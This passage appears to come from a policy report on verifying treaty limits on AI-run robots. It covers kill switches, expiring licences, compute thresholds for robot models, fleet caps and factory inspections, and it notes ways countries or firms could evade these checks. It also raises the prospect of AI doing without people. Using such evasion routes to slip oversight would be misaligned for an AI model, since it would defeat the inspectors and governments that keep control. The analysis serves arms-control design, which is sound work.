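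A remote shut-off could disable hijacked robots, but not ones that had been cut off from the network. Expiring licences could solve that problem. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless their owner regularly renews a digital licence, and robots could have the same feature. If a country moved some robots to a secret site, they would stop when their licences ran out.

The harder problem is who would control the switch. Chinese control would not reassure the United States, while American control would give a rival the power to stop China's factories at the start of a war. The two governments might agree that both had to approve a shutdown, but then either could block it.

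Physical limits would be easier to check than software. *AI Verification*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers how to tell whether a machine contains an AI and which functions the AI could command. A software update can't give a robot hands or let an AI move arms it isn't connected to. An inspector could confirm either limit by opening the machine, though a mechanic could later reverse it.

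### What to limit instead

Governments could limit the AI models that run robots instead of counting robot bodies. They could then use the same inspections as a treaty on AI, but robot models need much less computing power to train. Suppose a leading AI model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train and a robot model takes 1% of that, or 10²⁴. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of the robot model's training, because the draft's threshold is 10²². Aguirre's proposal would not require a licence, because its threshold is 10²⁵.

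The limit would also have to come before anyone trained a dangerous model. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so a copy fits on a portable drive. He thinks it could be impossible for a country to prove that it had deleted every copy. Once a model existed that could run a capable humanoid, inspectors would have to monitor the chips inside robots as well as those in data centres.

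A treaty might bar any single control system from commanding more than 10,000 robots. This limit would not affect most small businesses, and it would reduce the damage from a single hijacking. Large fleets are easier to find than single machines because they need charging stations, spare parts and repair crews. But a company could divide its fleet between ten subsidiaries that all used the same software, so inspectors would have to count the robots that shared a model or a source of updates, whoever owned them. Even then, a country could have millions of robots in separate fleets, so AI might still be able to do without people.

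Governments could instead limit factories that make robots without human workers, since those could increase the number of robots fastest. This would leave far fewer sites to inspect, and a factory is much harder to move than a robot. Inspectors could ask a plant to send its workers home for a day and see whether production continued. If it did, the plant would be able to run without them for at least a day. If it stopped, inspectors would learn less, because the managers could have programmed the machines to stop when the workers left.
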